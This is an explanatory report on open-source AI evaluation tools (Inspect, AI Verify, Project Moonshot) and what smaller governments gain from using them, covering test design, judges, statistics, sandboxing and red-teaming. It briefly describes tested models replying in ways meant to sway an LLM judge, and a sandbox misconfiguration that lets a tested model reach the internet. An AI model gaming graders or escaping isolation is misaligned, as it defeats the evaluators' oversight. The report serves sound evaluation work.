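# Open-source AI evaluation tools and the transfer of testing skill to smaller governments

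## What an AI evaluation is and what a government needs to run one

An AI evaluation is a set of test items for an AI model or system, with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build AI models evaluate them, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to run their own evaluations. A few of those governments also publish their testing software. The UK AI Security Institute offers a free package called Inspect, and Singapore offers AI Verify and Project Moonshot.

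Free software of this kind is most attractive to smaller governments, here meaning any government without a large, well-funded AI testing institute, whatever its population. It saves them money, but it is less clear how much testing skill they gain from it. An official who installs Inspect may have a score for a model the same day and still be unable to explain what the score means or whether the test was the right one to run. Shared tools might help governments learn to test models independently, or they might leave them running tests they can neither design nor interpret. Understanding what running a test involves helps in judging which is more likely.

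### One small evaluation, from question to conclusion

The introductory page of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* explains a toy evaluation based on the Sally-Anne test from psychology. In the original test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and a child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally has a false belief.

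For concreteness, suppose that an education ministry is thinking of buying a tutoring chatbot. A good tutor has to work out what a pupil wrongly believes, so the ministry decides to test for that. This is the first step: choosing what to measure, and why. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before they run anything, because the definition limits what they can later claim. (The Network, as it will be called from here on, is a group of government testing bodies; more on it below.)

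An evaluation also needs test items. Each item in the Inspect example has an input, which is the prompt, and a target, which is the right answer. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry".

But this item doesn't test for false beliefs. Hannah moved the sweater herself, so she knows where it is, and a model can get the answer by finding the last place the sweater went. A false-belief question would have to be about Noah, who presumably still thinks the sweater is in the bucket. The only other item printed on the page tests memory, by asking where some boots were at the beginning of a story. Items like these are useful as controls, since a model that loses track of the boots will fail the harder questions even if it can reason about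 beliefs. But if the ministry averages them in with the rest, its "false belief" score will partly measure memory. The Network recommends measuring such sub-components separately. The general issue is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability or behaviour its users think it measures. This isn't a flaw in Inspect, whose makers call a first example of this kind "fairly trivial". The code runs equally well whether or not the items test what they are supposed to, so somebody has to read them to notice the problem.

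The ministry then has to query the model. The Inspect example does this in three chained steps: the software prompts the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and has the model criticise its own answer. Drop the last step and the score may change. Adjusting prompts, settings and tools so that a test shows what a model can do is known as elicitation, and it carries a trap. If the ministry tries ten prompts and reports the best score, it has partly fitted the prompt to those particular items. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70–80% of the items and keep 20–30% untouched for the final score. Of a 100-item test, that leaves 20 to 30 items. (With a very large set, the tuning share can be much smaller.)

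Models rarely reply with one word, which complicates scoring. A reply such as "the pantry, although Noah would try the bucket" is correct but also names a wrong location. The Inspect example therefore uses an LLM judge, a second language model that compares each reply with the target. The judge can make mistakes, so the Network wants evaluators to check its verdicts against human ones on a representative sample.

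After that, someone should read the transcripts, which are the full record of what the model received, did and answered. A model can score zero because it misunderstood the instructions, refused to answer or really did get Noah's beliefs wrong, and only the transcript shows which of these happened. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members regard some checking of this kind as necessary even for evaluators with few resources.

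Now suppose the chatbot gets 20 of the 25 held-back items right, or 80%. For a proportion $p$ of correct answers on $n$ items, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{25}} = 0.08,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 64% to 96%. A rival chatbot with 22 right would look better in a table, but these data can't tell the two apart. With 400 items the interval would shrink to about 76–84%.

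This calculation also depends on what the 80% measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of work at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The interval above is for the second, which is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. The ministry also cares more about the second, because pupils will ask questions that aren't on the test.

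Finally, the ministry has to decide what to do with the score. The score applies to similar word problems, such as more stories about pantries and buckets, and it's a further leap to conclude that the AI can handle a twelve-year-old's misconceptions about fractions. So a good score might justify a second test built from real pupils' mistakes, but it probably doesn't justify a purchase. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute, which recommends working backwards from the decision. This means first settling what the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step, then starting with something lightweight. Had the ministry done this, it might have skipped the word-problem test.

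### What the download contains

People often say that a government "has" an evaluation capability when they mean one of three different things.

The evaluation framework is the software that sends items to a model, manages any tools the model may use, scores the output and keeps logs. Inspect and Moonshot are both frameworks.

The evaluation is the content, which here means the stories, the targets and the rule for grading replies. Usage varies, and many researchers call a single set of items a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. Frameworks and evaluations are easy to confuse because they often come together. A companion project to Inspect, for example, has more than 200 evaluations. But the same framework can run a good evaluation or a bad one.

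Evaluation infrastructure is everything that an evaluation runs on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes compute, access to the models under test, datasets, testing tools, and the funding, agreements and institutions that keep all of these available over time. Even the toy example needs either an account with a model provider or a machine that can run a model locally. Larger evaluations need more. The UK institute wrote in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026) that researchers also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code and a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers, and that nearly every serious team had built these from scratch.

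A government that downloads an open-source evaluation tool gets the framework and a set of evaluations, but very little of the infrastructure. Published guides and code can make the infrastructure cheaper to build.

The UK institute released Inspect under the MIT licence, which the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* reproduces in full. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software free of charge, as long as copies keep the copyright and permission notices. A ministry can read the source code to see exactly how a scorer works, rewrite the scorer for its own language and pass the result to a neighbouring country without asking the UK institute for permission. If the institute stopped maintaining Inspect, another government could maintain its own copy, provided it had the programmers to do so.

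The licence also disclaims all warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose, and all liability. If a bug in a scorer leads a ministry to buy a bad chatbot, the ministry bears the loss. The licence does not oblige anyone to provide training or support, and it gives no rights over the commercial models that the software calls.

### Why governments want tests of their own

The UK set up the first state-backed AI safety institute in response to unexpectedly fast progress in AI. In the foreword to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister described this progress and called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". The institute opened in November 2023, when the government made its existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. The UK wanted its own people to understand the risks, because a government that can't test models has to rely on what developers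 choose to report.

Other governments soon set up similar bodies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with one by autumn 2024: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Germany did not decide to establish an institute until June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a body that started as a "virtual" institute, drawing on staff at two existing agencies, with a scientific role and no regulatory powers. Germany was arguably a smaller government at that point under the definition used here, because the term has little to do with size or wealth.

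Smaller governments have a further reason to test for themselves, which is that an institute in London or Singapore may not test the languages people use in Kigali. The Network's members agree that a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use it, and they want evaluations to consider different languages and cultures.

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the UK, France, the EU, the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Kenya is the only African member, and no members are from Latin America or South Asia. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name, dropping the word "safety", and the UK became coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change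 as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Members have also planned and run several joint tests, which provide some of the best evidence on how governments divide the work of testing.

### Five levels of skill

It's useful to divide "being able to test AI" into five abilities, because they differ a lot in difficulty and a government can have some without the others.

1. Running a test. Staff can install a framework, connect a model and get a score from an evaluation that someone else wrote.
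2. Choosing its settings. They can pick prompts, the number of attempts and a judge to suit the question, and can defend those choices.
3. Interpreting results. They can tell a real failure from a broken test, put honest error bars on a score, and judge which decisions it supports.
4. Designing tests. They can define a harm or ability that matters locally, and write items and a scoring rule that capture it.
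5. Sustaining the work. They can repeat all of this as new models arrive, which takes staff, money and model access over years.

The Network's 2026 guide covers the first two levels in detail. It touches on the third with advice on transcripts and uncertainty, but the Network explicitly excluded interpreting results and building new evaluations. Those exclusions are reasonable for a first guide to automated tests, though they mean that the guidance most closely related to the free tools gives little help with the harder skills.

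Governments can reach the levels out of order. In a 2025 joint exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, which is level-four work, but Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running the models itself.

### Independence, and two views of what free tools do for it

In this report, an evaluation is independent if the evaluators choose the methods, interpret and publish the results, and can repeat the work without another body's permission. Most discussion of independence is about independence from the companies being tested. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 signatories asked that outside evaluators keep full editorial control, that AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on what they find.

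The open letter's demands aren't enough for a smaller government. Adan and colleagues also require that it be free from undue influence by its infrastructure provider, which may be a friendly government or a cloud company with no stake in the result. They add that it needs the practical ability to run and repeat tests and the institutional continuity to keep testing. A ministry could meet every demand in the letter and still have to stop testing when its free cloud credits ran out.

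The UK AI Security Institute hopes its free releases will help others build rigorous capability "without starting from zero", and reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect. It also cites Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, which gave up its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. Free tools could plausibly help newcomers learn to test models, because staff who don't have to write logging code have more time to read transcripts, notice bad test items and change them, as the open licence allows. Apollo is weak evidence for this, however, because it already knew how to test models. Inspect saved it engineering time, but beginners may lack something else.

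After studying twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's joint exercises, Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in evaluation doesn't by itself bring authority over it. They see a "control gap" underlying the shortage of resources, in which people contribute tasks, translations or data while others set the priorities, methods and terms of publication. More resources on the same terms would not close this gap. But their evidence is mostly about shared projects and borrowed compute. A ministry that downloads Inspect can modify it without asking anyone, so the argument applies less directly to the software than to everything else needed to use it.

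Much of the disagreement is about whether running other people's tests tends to lead staff to interpret them and then write their own. If it does, free software is a good start even where most other things are missing. But if the later skills depend mainly on money, model access and a say in the design, a government could run borrowed tests for years without getting past level one.

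## Inspect: how the UK's evaluation framework works

Staff who run other people's tests are more likely to go on to write their own if they can see and change how the tests work, and Inspect lets them see and change nearly all of a test. A basic evaluation takes about ten lines of Python, most of which specify choices that somebody has to make, so building one is the easiest way to understand the framework.

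Take the education ministry again, which now collects real mistakes from maths teachers and writes a test around them.

### A test of pupils' mistakes

As the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* explains, an Inspect evaluation is a task that combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Without its import lines, the ministry's task might be:

```python
@task
def pupil_mistakes():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("mistakes.csv"),
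        solver=[
            system_message("You help maths teachers. Reply in one sentence."),
            generate(),
        ],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

The dataset is a table, and each row is a sample with its input and target. Two rows of the ministry's file could look like this:

| input | target |
|---|---|
| A pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. What does the pupil believe? | You add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms |
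| A pupil says 0.35 is bigger than 0.4. What does the pupil believe? | You compare decimals by reading the digits after the point as whole numbers |

The wording of the targets matters a lot. Suppose a chatbot replies that the first pupil forgot to find a common denominator. That's true, but the target describes what the pupil did instead. The ministry has to decide with teachers whether to count the reply as correct, because the software has no setting that determines this.

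The ministry could avoid the problem by making the test multiple choice. Inspect would then shuffle the options and check the letter the model chose, which requires no judgement. But a model that can pick out the mistake from four options may not be able to name it without them, so the test would be easier and would measure a somewhat different skill.

The task is the wrapper around all this. The `@task` line lets staff run the file from the command line:

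```
inspect eval mistakes.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna --limit 50
```

The limit restricts the run to 50 samples, which saves money while staff are still fixing problems. They can try another model by changing one argument. The UK AI Security Institute lists built-in support for more than 20 model providers, as well as for models on a user's own machines. Without this support, somebody would have to write code for each provider, because providers differ in how they accept requests.

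The command above tests only the model, but a commercial tutoring chatbot typically also includes the vendor's own instructions and filters. To test the product that pupils would use, the ministry would need a programmer to write an extension that connects the chatbot to Inspect.

The solver is the part that produces answers. The ministry's solver first uses `system_message()` to give the model its role, then calls the model with `generate()`. Even a solver this simple involves a choice, since a one-sentence limit may lower the score of a model that does better when it reasons at length.

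A good human tutor would often ask the pupil a question before diagnosing anything. The tutorial has an example in which a model can request a hint, and the ministry could adapt it by storing each pupil's follow-up remark with the sample:

```python
state = await generate(state)
if "ASK" in state.output.completion:
    remark = state.metadata["pupil_remark"]
    state.messages.append(ChatMessageUser(content=remark))
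    state = await generate(state)
```

The model now gets a second turn if it uses the "ASK" convention, which the system message would have to explain. This version is arguably a better test of tutoring, but its scores wouldn't be comparable with the first version's.

Solvers can also be agents, in which the model acts over many turns and uses tools. Inspect's built-in agent, `react()`, runs a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and sees the result, until it submits an answer. A tool is a Python function with a written description, which the model uses to work out what the function is for. In the tutorial's example, a hacking puzzle, the model gets a command line, three attempts and at most 30 messages to find a hidden piece of text. These limits affect the score. If a model solves a puzzle half the time on one attempt, three independent attempts would give a success rate of $1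 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$.

Large institutes have to make these choices too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used the built-in agent when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in May 2026. It set budgets of one million weighted tokens (tokens are the units of text a model processes) on two benchmarks and half that on a third. It also reproduced one of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in its own configuration. A smaller government could copy this check, which takes few resources.

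### The sandbox

The mistakes test needs no sandbox because the model only writes text. But if the ministry lets the chatbot run Python to check its sums, the code should run in an isolated environment where it can't damage anything, because it comes from the system under test.

Inspect stays outside this environment and sends commands into it. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides isolation into three questions: which tools the model has, how well the host machine is protected, and what the model can reach over the network. The usual choice is a Docker container, a lightweight isolated environment that many programmers already use. For high-risk tests, the toolkit also supports full virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation.

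A ministry can accidentally give the model it is testing internet access. If the ministry supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from the network. Someone might then write a Compose file, the standard way to configure Docker containers, to give the container more memory. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, this file replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. The model can therefore go online unless the file includes the line `network_mode: none`. The evaluation will probably run just as well as before, so nothing prompts anyone to check.

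Inspect's sandboxing has several pitfalls. The `local` sandbox type uses the machine's own file system and provides no isolation. Custom tools run outside the container, except for the commands they explicitly send to the sandbox. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to work, but leaves security updates to the user. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, says in the guide to its own Inspect-based platform that network rules differ between sandbox types, so users should verify them for each.

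### The scorer and the log

The scorer compares each reply with its target. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers* describes a range of scorers, the simplest of which match text. If the target is 5/6 and the model replies "It's 5/6, not 2/5", the `match()` scorer marks the reply wrong because by default it looks for the target at the end. The `includes()` scorer marks it right, but would also accept "It can't be 5/6".

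Text matching doesn't work for sentences about what pupils believe, so the ministry's task uses `model_graded_fact()`, which has an LLM judge decide whether the reply contains the fact in the target. The code above doesn't specify a judge, so Inspect uses the model under test. If the ministry compares two chatbots this way, each grades its own answers, and the more lenient grader may get the higher score. Adding an argument such as `--model-role grader=anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6` to the command fixes this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* also describes a setting that makes Inspect stop with an error if nobody has chosen a judge, but it is optional, so it mostly protects people who already know about the problem.

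Providers often run models with some randomness by default, so a judge model can pass a borderline reply on one run and fail it on the next. Users can reduce the randomness or have several judges vote. The built-in judges also have some protection against replies written to influence the grade, for example by including a line that looks like a passing mark.

Inspect leaves a reply out of the average when the judge's verdict on it is unreadable. If the judge passes 18 of 25 replies, fails 4 and returns something unreadable for the other 3, Inspect reports 18/22, or 82%. Counting those 3 as failures would give 72%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* treats an unreadable verdict as the judge's failure, not as evidence about the model. But if the model under test ignores a required answer format, the standard text scorers count that as a wrong answer. Both rules seem sensible, but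 anyone who sees the 82% needs to know that it is based on 22 replies, not 25. Inspect records the number of unscored samples.

Each run writes a log, and the command `inspect view` opens it in a web browser. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* describes how users can move from the summary to individual message histories and scoring decisions. This may be the most useful part of the package for the ministry, because a maths teacher who can't program can open a transcript, read the reply about common denominators and disagree with the judge. Programmers can load the logs as tables with one row per sample, then sort or group the rows.

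### Ready-made tests and transcript scanning

Few users start from scratch. Inspect Evals is a collection of published benchmarks that volunteers and paid maintainers have rewritten to run in Inspect, usually with a single command. The UK institute's figure of more than 200 evaluations counts runnable tasks. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* reports more than 120 evaluations, which together contain more than 200 tasks. The science benchmark ARC, for example, has an easy task and a challenge task.

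The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* catalogue covers coding, cybersecurity, mathematics, safeguards and many other subjects. A few entries focus on particular places or languages, including a test of knowledge about Ugandan culture, questions from Thailand's national school exam and school maths problems in ten languages. The mathematics entries test whether models can solve problems, but none tests whether they can identify someone else's mistakes, so the education ministry would still have to write its own test.

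Ready-made tests also need checking. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintained the collection, describe their methods in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. They ran leading models on part of each test and looked for scores within 5% of the published ones. Larger gaps were fairly common, because the original researchers often hadn't published their exact settings. To save money, contributors often checked only a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data. A sample that small can miss rare faults.

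Arcadia Impact, the organisation then running the project, asked users for feedback in September 2025 and got detailed replies from six staff at the UK institute and two at CAISI. The problems included crashes, badly configured tools that lowered scores without any error message, and changes in other software that altered how a test behaved without anyone noticing. Some users didn't trust the implementations and ran their own checks. Arcadia reported this in a request for funding, so it had a reason to stress the problems. Still, if staff at two of the best-resourced institutes felt they had to check these tests, a beginner shouldn't assume they work.

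Since 8 May 2026, new tests stay in their authors' own repositories and Inspect Evals only lists them. Most quality checks now inform users without blocking a listing. This makes it easier for a ministry to share its own tests, but leaves more checking to whoever downloads them.

The other companion tool, Inspect Scout, is for reading transcripts in bulk. Its developer is Meridian Labs, a company whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. A user writes a "scanner", which puts a question to a model about every transcript:

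```python
@scanner(messages="all")
def solved_it_instead():
    return llm_scanner(
        question="Did the reply correct the sum without naming the mistake?",
        answer="boolean",
    )
```

If this scanner flags 40 replies out of 400, the ministry can read those 40 first. Simpler scanners search for words or patterns, but this one is another LLM judge and can be wrong in the same ways. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* therefore describes how to compare a scanner's verdicts with labels that people have given transcripts by hand, which the ministry has to supply.

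### Why the UK released it, and who uses it

The UK institute released Inspect on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) gives the aim as "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, hoped other safety institutes would build on Inspect, and presented the release as a way to give back to open-source AI developers.

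Allaire makes a more practical case in *Announcing Inspect Evals*. Organisations had been building the same benchmarks separately, so they duplicated work and didn't review each other's code. I see no reason to doubt this. The UK benefits as well. An engineer at the institute told Arcadia that bug reports from Inspect Evals users had helped guide the development of Inspect.

The argument from consistency is weaker, because two governments can both use Inspect and still choose different solvers, budgets and judges, and so get different scores for the same model. If they use the same setup throughout, any mistakes in it affect them both. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that an error in a central collection could spread to everyone who uses it, and that a standard set of tests could leave important abilities unmeasured.

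More than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect by June 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute, up from just over 50 in November 2024. After its three-month trial, Apollo Research now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built an open-source cloud platform on it, and a member of METR's technical staff calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. However, both Apollo and METR already had specialists.

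The same announcement doesn't name the "other government institutions" that use Inspect. CAISI is the clearest case, since its account of the DeepSeek tests mentions Inspect's agent. The UK institute separately lists CAISI among the organisations it helped to adopt the sandboxing tools. Governments can also develop their own tools. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) reports that it released its own evaluation software as open source in September 2025.

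No government in a developing country appears to have publicly reported using Inspect. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools has an entry for the UK AI Security Institute's framework, but it lists no use cases. This is weak evidence that no such government uses it, because anyone can download Inspect without telling the institute, and few ministries would think of filling in an OECD form. Still, the known adopters offer almost no information about how well Inspect works for a smaller government.

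### What the code can teach, and what it assumes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* recommends its ready-made tests as a learning resource. This has some merit, because a short Inspect file shows the prompt, the scoring rule and the number of attempts together. Someone who reads twenty of these files will see that a "score" can mean many different things and will learn reusable ways to build tests.

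Readers who can spot flaws in the documentation's examples have a decent chance of spotting them in real tests. One example in the tutorial asks a judge model whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and accepts the tested model's answer only if the judge replies exactly "yes", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. If the judge replies "Yes." with a full stop, the tested model loses the mark. An example scanner in the Scout documentation looks for a word at the very start of the reply. If the reply opens with asterisks, as it would if the model put "Yes" in bold, the scanner records that it found no problem. These are simplified teaching examples, and the built-in judges handle unreadable verdicts better.

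The code is much less informative about why a test's authors chose those items, or about the test's construct validity.

There's some evidence that people learn by contributing. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week groups of five to ten engineers under a technical manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan for turning a published test into Inspect code, had the manager and a peer review it, and then built the test. One contributor told Arcadia that the reviewers' suggestions had helped him learn. But the volunteers were mostly software engineers learning about evaluation, and they learned as much from reviewers as from the code. This route has also narrowed because the project now accepts code changes only from pre-approved contributors, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

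Running a ready-made Inspect test takes little more than a command line and an account with a model provider. Writing a test takes ordinary Python, and custom solvers and scorers require more advanced Python, including asynchronous functions. Coding agents have lowered this barrier a lot. The institute publishes its documentation in a form meant for language models, and a plugin teaches coding agents to monitor Inspect runs and analyse the results. An official could plausibly describe the mistakes test in plain English and have working code within an hour.

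The statistics are harder to delegate if users don't know what to ask for. Most of the built-in scorers report accuracy and a standard error. For right-or-wrong scores on small samples, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, but users have to request it. For 20 correct answers out of 25, the Wilson interval is about 61% to 91%, where the rough formula gave 64% to 96%.

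A bigger error is possible if the ministry takes ten kinds of mistake and writes ten versions of each. It has 100 items, but a model that understands one version will probably understand the other nine. With 80% correct, the ordinary standard error is 4 percentage points. For groups of $m$ items whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of about

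$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$ this is about 2.3, so the true figure is more than 9 points. Inspect can correct for such clusters, but only if the user labels the groups and asks for the correction.

Comparing two chatbots also takes care. Suppose one answers 20 of 25 questions correctly and the other answers the same 20 plus two more. If the ministry treats the two results as unrelated, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −12 to 28 points. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing the models question by question, which here narrows the interval to about −3 to 19 points without adding any questions. The interval still includes zero, so the ministry can't say which chatbot is better.

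Security knowledge matters only when models run code, so a ministry that tests chatbots on written questions can put off acquiring it. For agent tests, security knowledge is probably the most demanding requirement. A coding agent can write the Compose file, but someone at the ministry has to know to check whether the container can reach the internet.

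## AI Verify and Project Moonshot: Singapore's testing tools

Inspect's users have to write, or at least read, some Python. Singapore's tools replace most of the code with menus, checklists and ready-made reports, so more people in a government office can use them. AI Verify came first and tests predictive models, such as the ones banks use to score loan applicants. Project Moonshot tests language models and the applications companies build on them.

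### AI Verify: technical tests and a checklist

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its data protection commission launched a trial version of AI Verify on 25 May 2022 to get international feedback. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* dates the open-source release to 7 June 2023. According to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), the communications minister launched the Foundation the same day to develop testing tools with the open-source community for companies and regulators worldwide.

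The Foundation is partly a government body and partly an industry group. *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* (Abdullah, 2024) describes it as a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA. Its premier members include Google, Microsoft and AWS, which sell AI models or access to them, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nothing suggests that these companies have softened the tests, and anyone can inspect the code. Still, a government that wants independence from developers should know that they are members.

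AI Verify has two parts, a "testing framework" and a toolkit. Despite its name, the testing framework is a checklist about how an organisation builds and manages an AI system, so it isn't an evaluation framework in the sense used here. The toolkit is software that runs technical tests and combines the results with the checklist answers in a report.

The checklist covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. For each principle, it lists a desired outcome, processes for achieving it, and the evidence that shows an organisation has followed them. For transparency, one process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

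According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, only three principles also have technical tests: fairness, explainability and robustness. The tests suit models that have learned from labelled past cases to predict a category or a number. They work mainly on tables of data, with some support for images. The education ministry could use them on a model that predicts which pupils will drop out based on attendance and marks, but not on its tutoring chatbot.

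The ministry would upload the model with test data, and the toolkit would examine only the model's inputs and outputs. It tests robustness by altering the data in ways meant to change the model's predictions and measuring how far accuracy falls. It explains the predictions by estimating how much each feature, such as attendance, contributes to them. It tests fairness by comparing error rates between groups.

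The fairness test needs the most thought from the user, because there are several error rates and they can disagree. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 boys and 100 of 1,000 girls are going to drop out. The model flags 200 boys, 160 of them correctly, and 100 girls, 80 of them correctly. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged pupils who would have stayed, and it's 20% for both groups, so by this measure the model treats them equally. The false positive rate is the share of staying pupils whom the model wrongly flags:

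$$\text{boys: } \frac{40}{800} = 5\%, \qquad \text{girls: } \frac{20}{900} \approx 2.2\%.$$

By this measure, a boy who would have stayed is more than twice as likely to get a false flag. The toolkit offers both measures and a decision tree for choosing between them, but the choice depends on what happens to a pupil who is flagged. The ministry may worry more about the pupils the model misses if a flag brings free tutoring, but false flags matter a lot if they go on a permanent record.

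### What an AI Verify report shows

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report on an invented company's credit-risk model. Its summary page lists three completed technical tests and 85 process checks, of which the company answered 32 "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable". A "yes" means the company has documents showing that it carried out the process, but these do not necessarily show that the process worked. Either an outside assessor or the company itself can complete the checklist.

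The robustness page reports that accuracy fell from 50% to 26% on the altered data, and it recommends ways to make the model more robust. The model sorts applicants into two groups, so if the groups are the same size, random guessing would also be about 50% accurate, which the page doesn't mention. The explainability page lists gender and race among the eight features that drive the model's predictions. It advises on how much of this to share with stakeholders, but not on whether a lender should use gender or race at all.

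The model is a mock-up, so its quality doesn't matter. But the explanatory text looks like a template, so real reports could have the same gaps. A reader who knows a little machine learning would spot both problems quickly, while one who relied on the text would probably miss them.

The Foundation updated the checklist on 29 May 2025 to cover generative AI, and it now has 106 checks. The toolkit's Apache 2.0 licence is permissive, like Inspect's, so a government can modify the toolkit freely. However, according to the sample report, only unmodified reports from the toolkit can use the name "AI Verify Report", so a ministry that rewrote the criteria to fit its own laws would lose the recognised label.

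### Running a benchmark in Moonshot

Singapore launched Project Moonshot on 31 May 2024. An IMDA official told Abdullah that organisations only had to connect the tool to their application and choose from existing criteria. This is roughly right once somebody has installed it. Installation requires Python 3.11, the version-control program Git and, for the browser interface, Node.js, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*. A technician can do this once, and colleagues can then work in a browser.

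Users first connect the system they want to test. For models from the big providers, they pick a ready-made connector and enter an API key, a password for the provider's service. If the ministry wants to test the vendor's finished chatbot, a programmer may have to write a custom connector, as with Inspect.

Next, the user chooses tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *Components of Moonshot* describes a recipe as a dataset combined with a metric, which is the scoring rule, and a cookbook as a collection of recipes. A recipe therefore works much like a task in Inspect. The user ticks one or more cookbooks, names the run and sets how many prompts to use from each dataset. Moonshot then produces a report with charts, along with a raw file of every prompt and answer.

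Many recipes also turn the score into a grade from A to E. In the Foundation's worked example, the tester tests whether a model is "robust against data disclosure". The model should refuse the prompts. GPT-4o judges whether each reply is acceptable, and a refusal rate of 50% earns a C.

This C is weak evidence that a ministry's chatbot would leak the pupil records it can already see. The sample prompt is an argument that it's fine to guess passwords to get into protected files, so it tests whether the model refuses to help an intruder. The metric is also one-sided, since a chatbot that refused every question would get 100% and an A.

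The grade boundaries are choices too. The AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, which describes an early version, includes a toxicity recipe that gives an A for any score from 0 to 19, where lower is better. If the score is the percentage of toxic replies, as the description suggests, a model could reply toxically to 19 of 100 prompts and still get an A. The prompts are deliberately provocative, so ordinary users would see far fewer toxic replies, but a ministry buying an AI tutor for twelve-year-olds would probably still want a stricter scale.

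Grades are unstable when a run uses few prompts. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Benchmarks* suggests trying a few prompts per dataset as a sanity check before running the full set, and its example uses five. Each answer then changes the score by 20 percentage points, the width of a full grade. If a model gets four of five right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 38% to 96%, or from a D to an A on a scale where higher is better. Five prompts are reasonable for a sanity check, but the resulting report looks finished, and someone who didn't run the test may mistake it for the full evaluation.

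### Red-teaming

Benchmarks use a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, a tester probes a system for weaknesses or unsafe behaviour, building each attempt on what they have seen so far. Moonshot's documentation uses the term only for adversarial prompts. IMDA also includes harmless or confusing prompts, because a system can fail without anyone attacking it.

In Moonshot, the user opens a session, connects up to about five systems and sends them all the same prompt at once. The replies appear side by side. The user can also switch on an attack module, which automatically generates variations on a starting prompt. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run RedTeaming* lists 13 modules. Some introduce misspellings or replace words with similar ones, and one has a second model hold a whole conversation with the system under test. Two modules need access to GPT-4, so using them costs money and depends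 on another company.

A few of Moonshot's modules reflect its origin in Singapore. One swaps standard English for Singaporean and Malaysian slang, and another writes test sentences in Singlish. A third checks whether answers about jobs change when the prompt mentions a person's gender or race, and its list of races is Malay, Chinese, Indian, White, Black and African-American. This design suits Singapore, and other governments can use it as a model for their own modules. But a ministry in Kenya or Peru would learn little about local prejudice until it replaced the list.

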